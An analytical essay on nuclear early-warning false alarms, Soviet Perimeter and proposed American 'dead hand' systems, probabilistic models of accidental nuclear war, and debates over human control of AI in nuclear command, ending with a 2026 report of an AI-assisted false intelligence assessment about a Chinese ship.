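NORAD's rules made this problem worse. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of them. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and it had high confidence in a warning if any two showed signs of an attack. In a crisis, intelligence could provide one of those signs, so a single false alarm from a sensor could be enough for high confidence. NORAD also worried about sabotage, so in a crisis it would count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

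Officers can reasonably consider intelligence when deciding how seriously to take an alarm. But intelligence about a crisis is a poor substitute for a second sensor, because it shows only that an attack has become more likely, not that missiles are in the air.

Podvig thinks Soviet officers found it easier to dismiss false alarms because they expected nuclear war to begin only after a long crisis or a conventional war. Stanislav Petrov reasoned this way in 1983. This expectation would have offered the least protection during a crisis.

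### When two sensors must agree

Suppose two warning channels each give two false alarms a year, every false alarm lasts ten minutes, and the channels fail independently. An alarm on the second channel overlaps with one on the first if it begins within ten minutes before or after it. That 20-minute window is 1/26,280 of a year, so the expected number of overlaps a year is

2 × 2 × 1/26,280

or one in about 6,600 years. Overlaps that also seemed to show the same attack would be rarer still.

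Marsh made a similar calculation for launch under attack, which in the thesis requires both infrared and radar detection. Marsh assumed one false alarm a year in total and required two alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch order. For intercontinental missiles, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first, which would happen about once in 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, it would happen about once in 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would "probably never" launch by accident under this policy.

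The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumption that the alarms are independent. In the earlier example, two channels each produce two false alarms a year. If 1 percent of one channel's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other, there will be 0.02 joint alarms a year, or one every 50 years. That is about 130 times the rate calculated for independent alarms.

Experience would be slow to reveal such a cause. In 20 years, the channel would give about 40 false alarms. If each had a 1 percent chance of setting off the other channel, there would still be a 67 percent chance that none did. A long run of alarms on one channel at a time is therefore weak evidence that two channels are independent. Engineers learn more by tracing the wires, computers and software that the channels share.

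### Three automatic rules

The known cases can also test machine launch authority. A computer might be told to fire as soon as a display shows an attack, when two types of sensor agree, or only after nuclear explosions. The table applies each of these three rules to the main alarms and to the November 1965 power failure, in which two displays wrongly showed nuclear explosions.

| Alarm | One displayed warning | Two sensor types agree | Detonations only |
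|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Moorestown, October 28, 1962 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Power failure, November 1965 | Does not fire | Does not fire | Could fire |
| Rocket body, October 1979 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | Fires | Depends on the data source | Does not fire |
| Soviet training launch, March 1980 | Fires | Depends on whether the sensors must agree on the target | Does not fire |
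| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Fires | Depends on the data source | Depends on the data source |
| Oko satellites, September 1983 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |

A computer that fired on one displayed warning would have started a war in eight of the nine cases. Requiring it to detect a large attack before firing would have helped in 1983, when the warning showed five missiles, and in 1995, when it showed a single rocket, but not in November 1979 or June 1980, when screens showed more than 1,000 missiles.

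The two-sensor rule does much better. In 1960 and 1962 there was no infrared satellite to confirm the radar warning. In 1983 the radars detected nothing, and in 1995 the satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields.

How the rule would have performed in the NORAD alarms depends on where the computer got its data. In November 1979 and June 1980, the direct lines from the sensors showed no attack, so a computer that compared those lines would not have fired, but one that used NORAD's processed messages might have. The simulated attack of 1979 could have included both satellite and radar reports, scripted to agree. For June 6, 1980, a timeline in the National Security Archive collection lists the false missiles on SAC's display next to the name of the BMEWS radars, which had detected nothing. A program reading that display could have counted false data from a broken chip as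 radar confirmation.

The March 1980 case has a different weakness. The missiles were real, so an infrared satellite and a radar could both have detected them correctly. Marsh's version of the rule also requires a predicted impact point in friendly territory, but the early prediction for one missile included parts of North America. The computer would have needed to wait for a better prediction, as the officers did.

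Waiting for detonations is the safest of the three rules, but it also needs reliable data. In 1965, faulty displays could have triggered a launch by a computer programmed to require only one or two explosions. On June 3, 1980, the Pentagon's screen falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed. A badly designed program might have counted those landings as explosions.

All nine cases are false alarms, however, so the table shows only how often each rule would have led to a mistaken launch. A computer that could never launch would have a perfect score. The cases are good evidence against launching on one displayed warning, but they can't show whether a more cautious rule would allow a response to a real attack.

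### People have had only half a test

The record of human judgment has the same problem. In every known case, no attack was under way, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right each time.

We can't judge the officers without knowing how often they recognize real attacks as well as how often they reject false ones, and there are no real attacks on record. Hart and Goldwater lacked this evidence when they asked whether the officers of June 1980 could have handled a real attack. Petrov's report has the same limitation, because one correct call at 50-50 odds is little evidence of a reliable method.

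People also cause false alarms. On January 13, 2018, residents of Hawaii received an emergency alert on their phones and televisions that began "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII." It ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL," according to Defense One's *What the Hell Happened in Hawaii?* (2018). An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent the alert by mistake during a drill, and no sensor had detected a missile.

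The Hawaiian system warned the public and was not connected to any weapons, so its false alarm was not a near launch. But people caused it, as they caused the alarms at the Moorestown radar in 1962 and at a Soviet radar site in 1978. These cases show that people also cause false alarms, as well as catching the ones machines make.

### Missing cases

The famous alarms are not a random sample. People remember the ones with large numbers on a screen, a sympathetic officer or a good quotation, so the best-known cases probably make a typical false alarm look more dangerous than it was. Podvig reports that Soviet alarms reached the General Staff's command post with some regularity, but only a few of them became well known.

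Secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding cases. Barrett and colleagues write that NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. They did not know of any more recent American false alarms, but thought NORAD's silence might be the reason. Podvig is more confident about the Soviet record. He calls it sparse but thinks it is good enough to be fairly sure that the most serious incidents are known.

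More complete records would improve estimates of how often systems give false alarms, but they would help little in estimating how often a false alarm leads to war, because the number of known accidental launches would presumably still be zero.

### What zero launches can show

As in the argument over *Fail-Safe*, a yearly risk *p* gives a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* years. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the value of *p* at which such a long quiet period would have only a 5 percent chance. The answer is close to

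3 / *n*

For the 66 years since the moon alarm at Thule, this gives a limit of about 4.5 percent a year. Any higher risk would make the quiet record surprising. The limit assumes a constant risk, but the risk has surely changed over that time.

This limit is weak because it is compatible with a risk of zero but also with one that most people would find intolerable. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 66 years without an accidental launch would be about 52 percent, so the record gives little basis for distinguishing that risk from zero.

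Counting alarms instead of years doesn't help much. None of the six Threat Assessment Conferences in Marsh's table led to a launch, but by the same method, that rules out only a launch probability above 39 percent per conference. Nobody thinks the real figure was close to that high, but that belief comes from knowledge of the procedures, not from the six cases.

### Models of the risk

To get a narrower estimate, analysts have to add assumptions. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the general method, which engineers also use for nuclear power plants and spacecraft. Analysts work out which sequences of events could lead to a catastrophe that has never happened, and estimate the probability of each step.

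Some early models assumed far more automation than existed. Marsh discusses one by Bernard Bereanu in which an American alarm automatically triggers an American launch, which triggers the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch. Marsh objected that people evaluated the data at every step.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached the most alarming estimate, that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 percent of the time during a lengthy crisis. The estimate assumes that the superpowers have adopted launch on warning. Wallace and colleagues thought both would feel forced to do so in a crisis, because short missile flights would otherwise leave almost no time to decide. They did not estimate how often such crises happen, so their figure is not the overall chance of war.

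Models of this kind depend heavily on how long it takes to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues, who built on this work, assumed that the time varies randomly around a mean *y*, so that the share of alarms still unresolved after *w* minutes is

*e*^(−*w*/*y*)

Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of *y*. Under launch on warning, it puts the most likely American decision time at about 20 minutes for an intercontinental missile and 3.25 minutes for a submarine missile. With these values, 0.3 percent of alarms would outlast the decision time for an intercontinental missile, and 40 percent would outlast the decision time for a submarine missile. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include 21 conferences about possible threats. If all of them involved intercontinental missiles, the chance that one stayed unresolved for too long would be about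 6 percent. If all of them involved submarine missiles, about eight would stay unresolved for too long.

Both the formula and the counts are open to doubt. Barrett and colleagues admitted that they based the formula mainly on mathematical reasoning rather than data. Most display conferences looked nothing like a massive attack, so an unresolved one might not have led anyone to consider launching.

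Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a mistaken warning. Their main assumptions were these:

- The Russian warning system works much like the American one, and false alarms have continued at the American rates of 1977 to 1983.
- A serious crisis most likely happens about once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days.
- Both countries require two types of sensor to confirm an attack in calm times, but only one in a crisis.
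- If a false alarm reaches a leader in a crisis, every probability of launching from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible.

They ran the model 10,000 times with different values. If leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm times, the average risk was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent, so the top of that range is 350 times the bottom. If leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis, the average was 1 percent and the median 0.3 percent.

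The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about leaders. In a crisis, that assumption amounts to an average 50 percent chance that a leader will launch, a figure based only on a lack of evidence. For calm times, Barrett and colleagues used one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which they believed a Russian leader had considered a launch and decided against it. Their formula then gives an average chance of one-third. But Podvig doubts that the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin in time for any decision. If he is right, the case should not count, the average goes back up to one-half, and the model's estimate of the risk rises because a real incident was less serious than they had believed.

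A similar problem affects the step from a Threat Assessment Conference to a Missile Attack Conference, the top level. In a simplified version of Barrett and colleagues' method, if *n* false alarms have passed without reaching the top level, the average chance that the next one will do so is 1 / (*n* + 2). With two alarms a year for 37 years, *n* is 74, and the expected number of top-level alarms is 2/76, or 0.026 a year. With one alarm a year, *n* is 37, and the expected number is 1/39, which is also about 0.026. Halving the number of false alarms hardly changes the estimate, because it also leaves less evidence that alarms stop short of the top level. Barrett and colleagues said this effect partly offset the benefit of fewer alarms.

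They checked their results against the absence of any accidental war from 1975 to 2012, which puts an upper limit of about 8 percent on the chance of such a war in any year. Their average estimates are well below that limit, but so is almost any estimate that people would take seriously.

Barrett and colleagues also compared their median with Martin Hellman's estimate that deterrence fails at a rate of about 1 percent a year. Hellman's figure looks similar, but it covers every route to nuclear war, not just false alarms, and they had taken their crisis rate from his work. Hellman sought only to estimate the risk to within about a factor of ten, and he considered 10 percent a year "almost surely too high." Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, later listed 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin, only some of which involve false alarms.

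Governments may not have a better estimate of the risk that a misread warning will start a war. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* found no sign that the United States consistently uses any particular method to assess that risk.

The models are more useful for comparing policies, because a doubtful assumption about leaders affects the risk both before and after a change. In the 2013 model, keeping each country's missile submarines far from the other's coasts cut the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year by giving leaders more time. Secretly taking both forces off alert half the time cut it to 0.5 percent. The second result follows almost directly from the assumption that a false alarm cannot cause a launch while the forces are off alert. The submarine result is more substantial, and it would hold even if the true risk were much lower than 0.9 percent, as long as most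 of that risk came from short decision times.

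## What is the case for automated launch?

There are three main arguments for automated launch. The first is that leaders may have too little time to decide. Two American deterrence specialists have proposed an automatic system because they think that time is shrinking. The second is that an attack may kill leaders before they can give an order. Soviet designers worked on an automatic system because they feared this. The third is that an enemy may find an automatic threat more believable than one a person must carry out. Two political scientists have found some evidence that automation makes nuclear threats more effective, although they oppose automating launch. The risk of false alarms is a strong objection to a machine that launches on warning data, but it is a much weaker objection if the machine waits for nuclear explosions.

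### How Perimeter works

Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev's time onward feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on the journalist David Hoffman's website. Vitalii Kataev, a former defense official, said in an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could not reach most Soviet missiles. He concluded that the Pershings' only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow.

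Perimeter was a backup channel for the launch order. If an attack had destroyed the normal communication lines, command missiles would take off and broadcast the order and the unlocking codes as they flew over the missile fields. The broadcast would last 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Pavel Podvig edited. Missiles in silos that received the broadcast could launch without any action by their crews.

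*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on November 13, 1984. The General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The command missile relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual in them.

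The 2001 chapter gives three conditions for launching without a direct order from the leaders:

1. The supreme commander has given permission in advance, probably together with the preliminary command that prepares the forces.
2. The equipment confirms that it has lost contact with the supreme commander.
3. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

Officers at a surviving command post could then order the launch. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes a similar account by Hoffman, in which the duty officers wait in hardened concrete globes deep underground.

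### Was there an automatic Dead Hand?

Writers often use "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" for the same thing, but the sources describe at least three different arrangements:

| Version | What would start the launch | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Leaders switch the system on after the first signs of an attack, and no order to stop arrives in time | Planners rejected it as potentially dangerous, because they might be unable to stop it |
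| Automatic Dead Hand | Sensors detect explosions and the equipment loses contact with the leaders | Sources disagree, but it probably never operated |
| Perimeter with officers | Officers give the order once all three conditions hold | Soviet forces deployed it |

The main contrary account comes from General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He told Hines and colleagues in December 1992 that a system then in place would launch all remaining missiles after sensing light, radioactivity and pressure, with "no need for anyone to push a button." When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he replied that the system was off and leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

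Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger but nobody built it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin himself. Both records come from notes, not recordings, so Korobushin or his interviewer may have confused the trigger with the command missiles, which did exist.

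Podvig reports that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and notifying the adversary. Soviet documents show that the idea had too little support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green noted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that some former officials said the Dead Hand never became operational in any form.

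The documents and Surikov's account make Podvig's version the most likely, but it leaves open how much the officers would decide. Blair wrote that a small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the officers would have. If their instructions require them to launch whenever the three conditions hold, they add little to an automatic system except the chance that they will refuse.

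No false alarm about approaching missiles, from the moon detected at Thule to the five launches reported to Petrov, could have triggered Perimeter by itself, because none involved an explosion. The original plan was much more vulnerable, because a false warning could have led leaders to switch the system on, and a communications failure could then have blocked the order to stop. Such a failure is easy to imagine, since SAC lost all its lines to Colorado at once in 1961.

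The power failure of November 1965 is the best historical objection to the automatic Dead Hand. A blackout can cut communications, and this one also made two displays falsely indicate nuclear explosions, so one failure could produce both signs the machine was designed to detect. Several sensors measuring different effects of an explosion would make a false detection less likely. But a machine might also retaliate after a single accidental nuclear explosion, whereas Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to.

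### Can automation reduce haste?

The most interesting argument for a system like Perimeter is that it gives leaders less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because they know that retaliation will follow even if they die.

Schelling had argued in 1960 that well-protected forces have the same effect. The effect depends on whether the country could still retaliate, and officers in a protected bunker or submarines at sea could make that likely without a machine giving the order. Automation would make retaliation more likely only if the officers might die or disobey, so the argument supports a secure backup much more than it supports machine launch authority.

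There is some evidence that Soviet leaders planned to use the extra time. Podvig's 2001 book called launch on warning their main option, but Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, corrected this by hand in his copy. According to his notes, published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), leaders could order a launch only after the first explosions. Podvig considers this one reason the forces were under no pressure to "use them or lose them."

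The interviews with Korobushin and Surikov count against Khromov's account. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system able to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and that an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. This shows that the system could support a fast launch, but not necessarily that leaders would have ordered one. Surikov's account is harder to reconcile with Khromov's because it implies that Perimeter had not reassured Soviet leaders. He said their basic posture was to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders did not trust their systems to survive an attack.

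Secrecy also limited Perimeter's benefit. The system could reassure Soviet leaders even if no one else knew about it, but it could deter an American attack on Moscow only if the Americans knew too. Dr. Strangelove makes the same point about the doomsday machine in Kubrick's film.

### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists who had worked on nuclear weapons for the US government or military, started a public argument with their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, for example, might arrive six minutes after launch.

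They considered three other responses. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or put its missiles close enough to its rivals to push them into negotiations. Their fourth option was a computer system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. Unlike Richard Garwin's design, it would not leave the president to judge whether an attack was under way.

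They stressed that their system would differ from Perimeter by making "its own assessment of the inbound threat." It would therefore launch on warning data, so the historical false alarms are direct evidence against it. Field (2019) noted this difference in *Strangelove redux* and doubted that a computer would have reached Petrov's conclusion. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Field interviewed, added that designers would have to train the software entirely on simulated attacks.

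In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) challenged the claim about warning time. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo cannot reach a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but have been for decades.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) disagrees about glide vehicles, arguing that they can evade sensors and cut decision time to less than ten minutes. Both claims may be partly right. Infrared satellites can detect the large rocket that carries a glide vehicle into space, but the vehicle then flies low, so radar may not confirm it until late. If so, the vehicle mainly delays confirmation by the second sensor, and firing before that confirmation would mean giving up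 dual phenomenology.

Automation would not help much with stealthy cruise missiles either. A computer can save the minutes that people spend deciding, but it can't respond to a missile that no sensor has detected.

Horowitz's main reply was that a country able to retaliate after an attack can tolerate shorter warning. Lowther and McGiffin object that this means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But an automatic launch would not stop the warheads already on their way, so those people would still die unless the system had deterred the attack. O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to protect command, such as mobile command posts, refueling the president's aircraft in flight, or sending submarines out with sealed orders to open if the government is destroyed.

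*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) proposes a more careful version with two modes. After an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the computer would only show the president the response chosen earlier for the most similar attack. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and warn the adversary, and the system would then respond to incoming weapons by itself.

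Manual mode has some merit, since presidents don't take part in the regular command exercises. Automatic mode would have more safeguards than the 2019 system, because a person would step in if several differently designed algorithms didn't agree. Lowther and McGiffin also want to keep dual phenomenology, which would have prevented a launch in most of the known false alarms. But different algorithms give little protection when they all receive the same false data, as they could have during the simulated attack of November 1979. And if an event matched none of the president's scenarios, the system would still look for the closest one.

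Lowther and McGiffin also say that Perimeter let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike and that an American system would serve "a similar purpose." But the automatic mode they describe would respond while the weapons were still in flight, before there was any strike to ride out. If it waited for explosions, the comparison would be much more accurate, and most of the historical false alarms would no longer be evidence against it. But it would then not address the shrinking decision time that led them to propose it.

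### Automation as a threat

Perimeter and the American proposals are meant to deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, consider a more aggressive use, in which a country invades a neighbor and threatens anyone who interferes. A nuclear-armed opponent would find such a threat hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the invader's own destruction. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might force the opponent to back down in the same way.

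*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the study behind their article, surveyed 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. All respondents first read an ambiguous warning. Each member of the public then read one of two explicit nuclear threats, one with Putin in control of the launch and the other with a computer in control. The members of Parliament read both, in random order.

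In the first survey, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human-controlled one. The 2026 article gives the difference as more than 13 points. Of those who read about the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. The second survey left out a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

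The results for members of Parliament were weaker:

| Average answer | Ambiguous threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change how likely respondents thought a nuclear attack or an accident was. They were still about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, a difference of ten or eleven people out of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz, who call the effects "meaningful but modest," suggest that respondents may have felt less sure of their estimates, or that an automated threat would be easier to cite as an excuse for backing down.

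A real government would have a harder time making the threat believable, because the survey told everyone that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. No country is likely to show an enemy its launch software, and a country that expects an advantage from automation has a reason to bluff. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader, least of all an authoritarian one, would hand over the launch decision, and an enemy who agrees will doubt the threat.

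False alarms are a strong reason not to use automation this way. The Russian computer in the scenario would fire when early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, without waiting for an explosion. People have mistaken geese and swans for military aircraft. Among the public, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz think this fear might help the country making the threat, since brinkmanship works by raising the risk of war. But it also gives NATO less reason to stay out of Estonia, because the computer might fire anyway.

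## Does the record apply to AI in nuclear command?

The record of false alarms is most relevant to AI where a system encounters something its designers did not expect and its users cannot check the result independently. It is less relevant where ordinary engineering could fix the old fault, or where AI could have compared more sources than busy officers did. Few people now propose letting AI launch nuclear weapons, so the more pressing problem is how much a person's approval protects against error when software has prepared everything that person sees.

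AI is already part of the work around nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps analyze large streams of data. Arms-control advocate Daryl Kimball quoted the remark in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo suggested the military was using Anthropic's AI in areas that included nuclear weapons and missile defense. Neither source shows that the military now uses AI to assess missile warnings.

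### Petrov as the human in the loop

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a "human in the loop" presumably have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Keating then repeats the popular but mistaken version of Petrov's story, in which he decided not to alert his superiors.

The mistake matters for AI policy because, in the popular version, safety depends on having one skeptical officer on duty. It probably also depended on several command posts and on a procedure that required waiting for explosions before launching.

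Petrov also knew both his computer and what a real attack should look like, but his successors may not know both. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, says that the people building the most advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

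Other writers use the old alarms to argue for AI. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that technical failures caused several of them and suggests that AI could help operators recognize a faulty sensor. Pavel Podvig concludes from the events of June 1980 that keeping people in the loop does not guarantee safety.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Keating traces the agreement to the belief that people should make the final decision despite their flaws, and attributes the appeal of Petrov's story to the same belief.

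Congress put a similar principle into section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025. The text, available from the legal database ETO AGORA, says AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons. This protects the steps after the president has decided, but does much less to guard against a false assessment that persuades the president to launch. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says the policy allows AI in early warning. A Senate bill, summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, also addresses the last step, by forbidding the Defense Department to use AI to carry out a nuclear launch.

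The UN General Assembly went further on December 1, 2025, with a resolution that covers more than the launch itself. It demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, according to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' list of opponents includes six of the nine nuclear-armed countries: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. American law already endorsed human action, so a no vote did not necessarily mean that a country wanted machines to launch. A wider resolution on military AI had much more support, passing in committee by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

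Neither the policy statement in the American law nor the UN resolution's central demand mentions a past false alarm. Japan Broadcasting Corporation's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that the resolution does express a more general concern that technical problems with AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

### Which of the old alarms could AI have caught?

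Agahi describes three ways AI might reduce false alarms. Software can use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, and Northrop Grumman was developing such a program for the US Space Force in 2024. AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. The first two are improvements on old methods, since American ground stations were already comparing signals with earlier Soviet launches in 1980.

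Trying these ideas on the historical cases gives mixed results:

| Alarm | What AI might have done | A simpler remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Moon at Thule, 1960 | Reject echoes whose speeds did not fit a missile | A fixed speed rule, or the frequency changes that engineers introduced |
| Moorestown radar, October 28, 1962 | Match the object with a list of satellites | Keep sending the operators notice of passing satellites |
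| Simulated attack, November 1979 | Probably little, because the data imitated a real attack | A separate computer for tests |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Notice that the missile counts did not match the sensors | Error checks, and test messages without missile counts |
| Oko satellites, 1983 | Perhaps recognize reflected sunlight | A second satellite with a different view |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Find Norway's launch notice and match it with the radar track | Deliver the notice to the radar operators |

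The case for AI is strongest in the Moorestown and Norwegian rocket incidents. In both, the information that would have explained the object existed, but the radar operators did not have it. Software that searches many sources at once could be very useful in such cases, provided someone has connected it to the right ones.

Every alarm in the table also had a simpler remedy, although engineers usually found it after the alarm had revealed the fault. AI is attractive because it might catch a fault nobody has listed.

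The comparison with the old computers is also closest here. A program that learns from examples can work without a hand-written rule for the moon, but only if its examples prepare it for the moon's radar echoes. Otherwise, it might flag the echoes as unlike its training data. A real nuclear attack would also be unlike that data, except for any simulations, so unfamiliarity alone is not enough to separate a false warning from a real one. And a program trained on simulated attacks might have been especially confident that the simulated attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was real.

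A better filter also changes how people should treat the alarms that get through. At the false-alarm rate of 1979 and 1980, with one real attack a century, about 0.4 percent of Threat Assessment Conferences would concern a real attack. Suppose AI removes 99 of every 100 false alarms, leaving 0.0267 a year, and misses no attacks. The share becomes

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0267)

or about 27 percent. Officers would be right to take each alarm much more seriously, but most of the alarms would still be false.

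Whether the filter makes war less likely depends on how much more readily leaders act on the alarms that remain. If it removed 99 of every 100 false alarms, but the chance of launching on each remaining one rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the yearly risk would not change. These figures are invented, and a hundredfold rise seems like a lot. With a smaller rise the filter would reduce the risk, so this is not a good reason to keep a noisy system, but whoever judges the remaining alarms should have evidence that did not pass through the filter.

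### When a person only approves

A person at the end of the chain may do little more than approve what the machine presents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone knows what meaningful control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up. The psychological part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and overlook signs of trouble that it has not flagged.

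In June 1980, the officers could compare the false missile counts with the sensor readings on the same boards. If software had instead merged everything into one assessment with a confidence score, an officer's agreement would have added no evidence that the assessment was correct.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system issues 100 false warnings and that an officer who checks the sensors recognizes a false warning 95 percent of the time. An officer who checks every warning would stop 95 of them. An officer who checks every fifth warning and approves the rest would stop only 19, even though there is still a human in the loop.

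Recent research on chatbots gives some reason to expect the second kind of officer. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes a Wharton study in which users spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender." In a Princeton study, a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. But neither study tested trained crews with checklists and other sensors, so they can't show how often a warning officer would defer to the AI.

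Slovic and Lin (2026) worry about leaders even when the information is accurate. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, describes a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about a winnable ground war with Iran and were offered a nuclear strike on a city that would end it sooner, with no more American troops killed. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other read that it would kill 2 million. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent in the first group and 27.6 percent in the second.

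The respondents then considered both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent. The larger strike seems to have made the smaller one look moderate.

The experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were members of the public rather than presidents. It is still relevant to AI that drafts a list of options, because the list might influence the choice even if everything in it is true. The same was true of the war plans that human staff wrote during the Cold War.

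### The Chinese ship

The incident that worries many of these writers began with an intelligence report rather than a warning sensor. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026), the report circulated in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, and said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Armed American troops prepared to board the ship, and military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

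One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." The first is a factual claim, while the second is the source's guess about how China would have responded. CNN could not learn what the cargo was. US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

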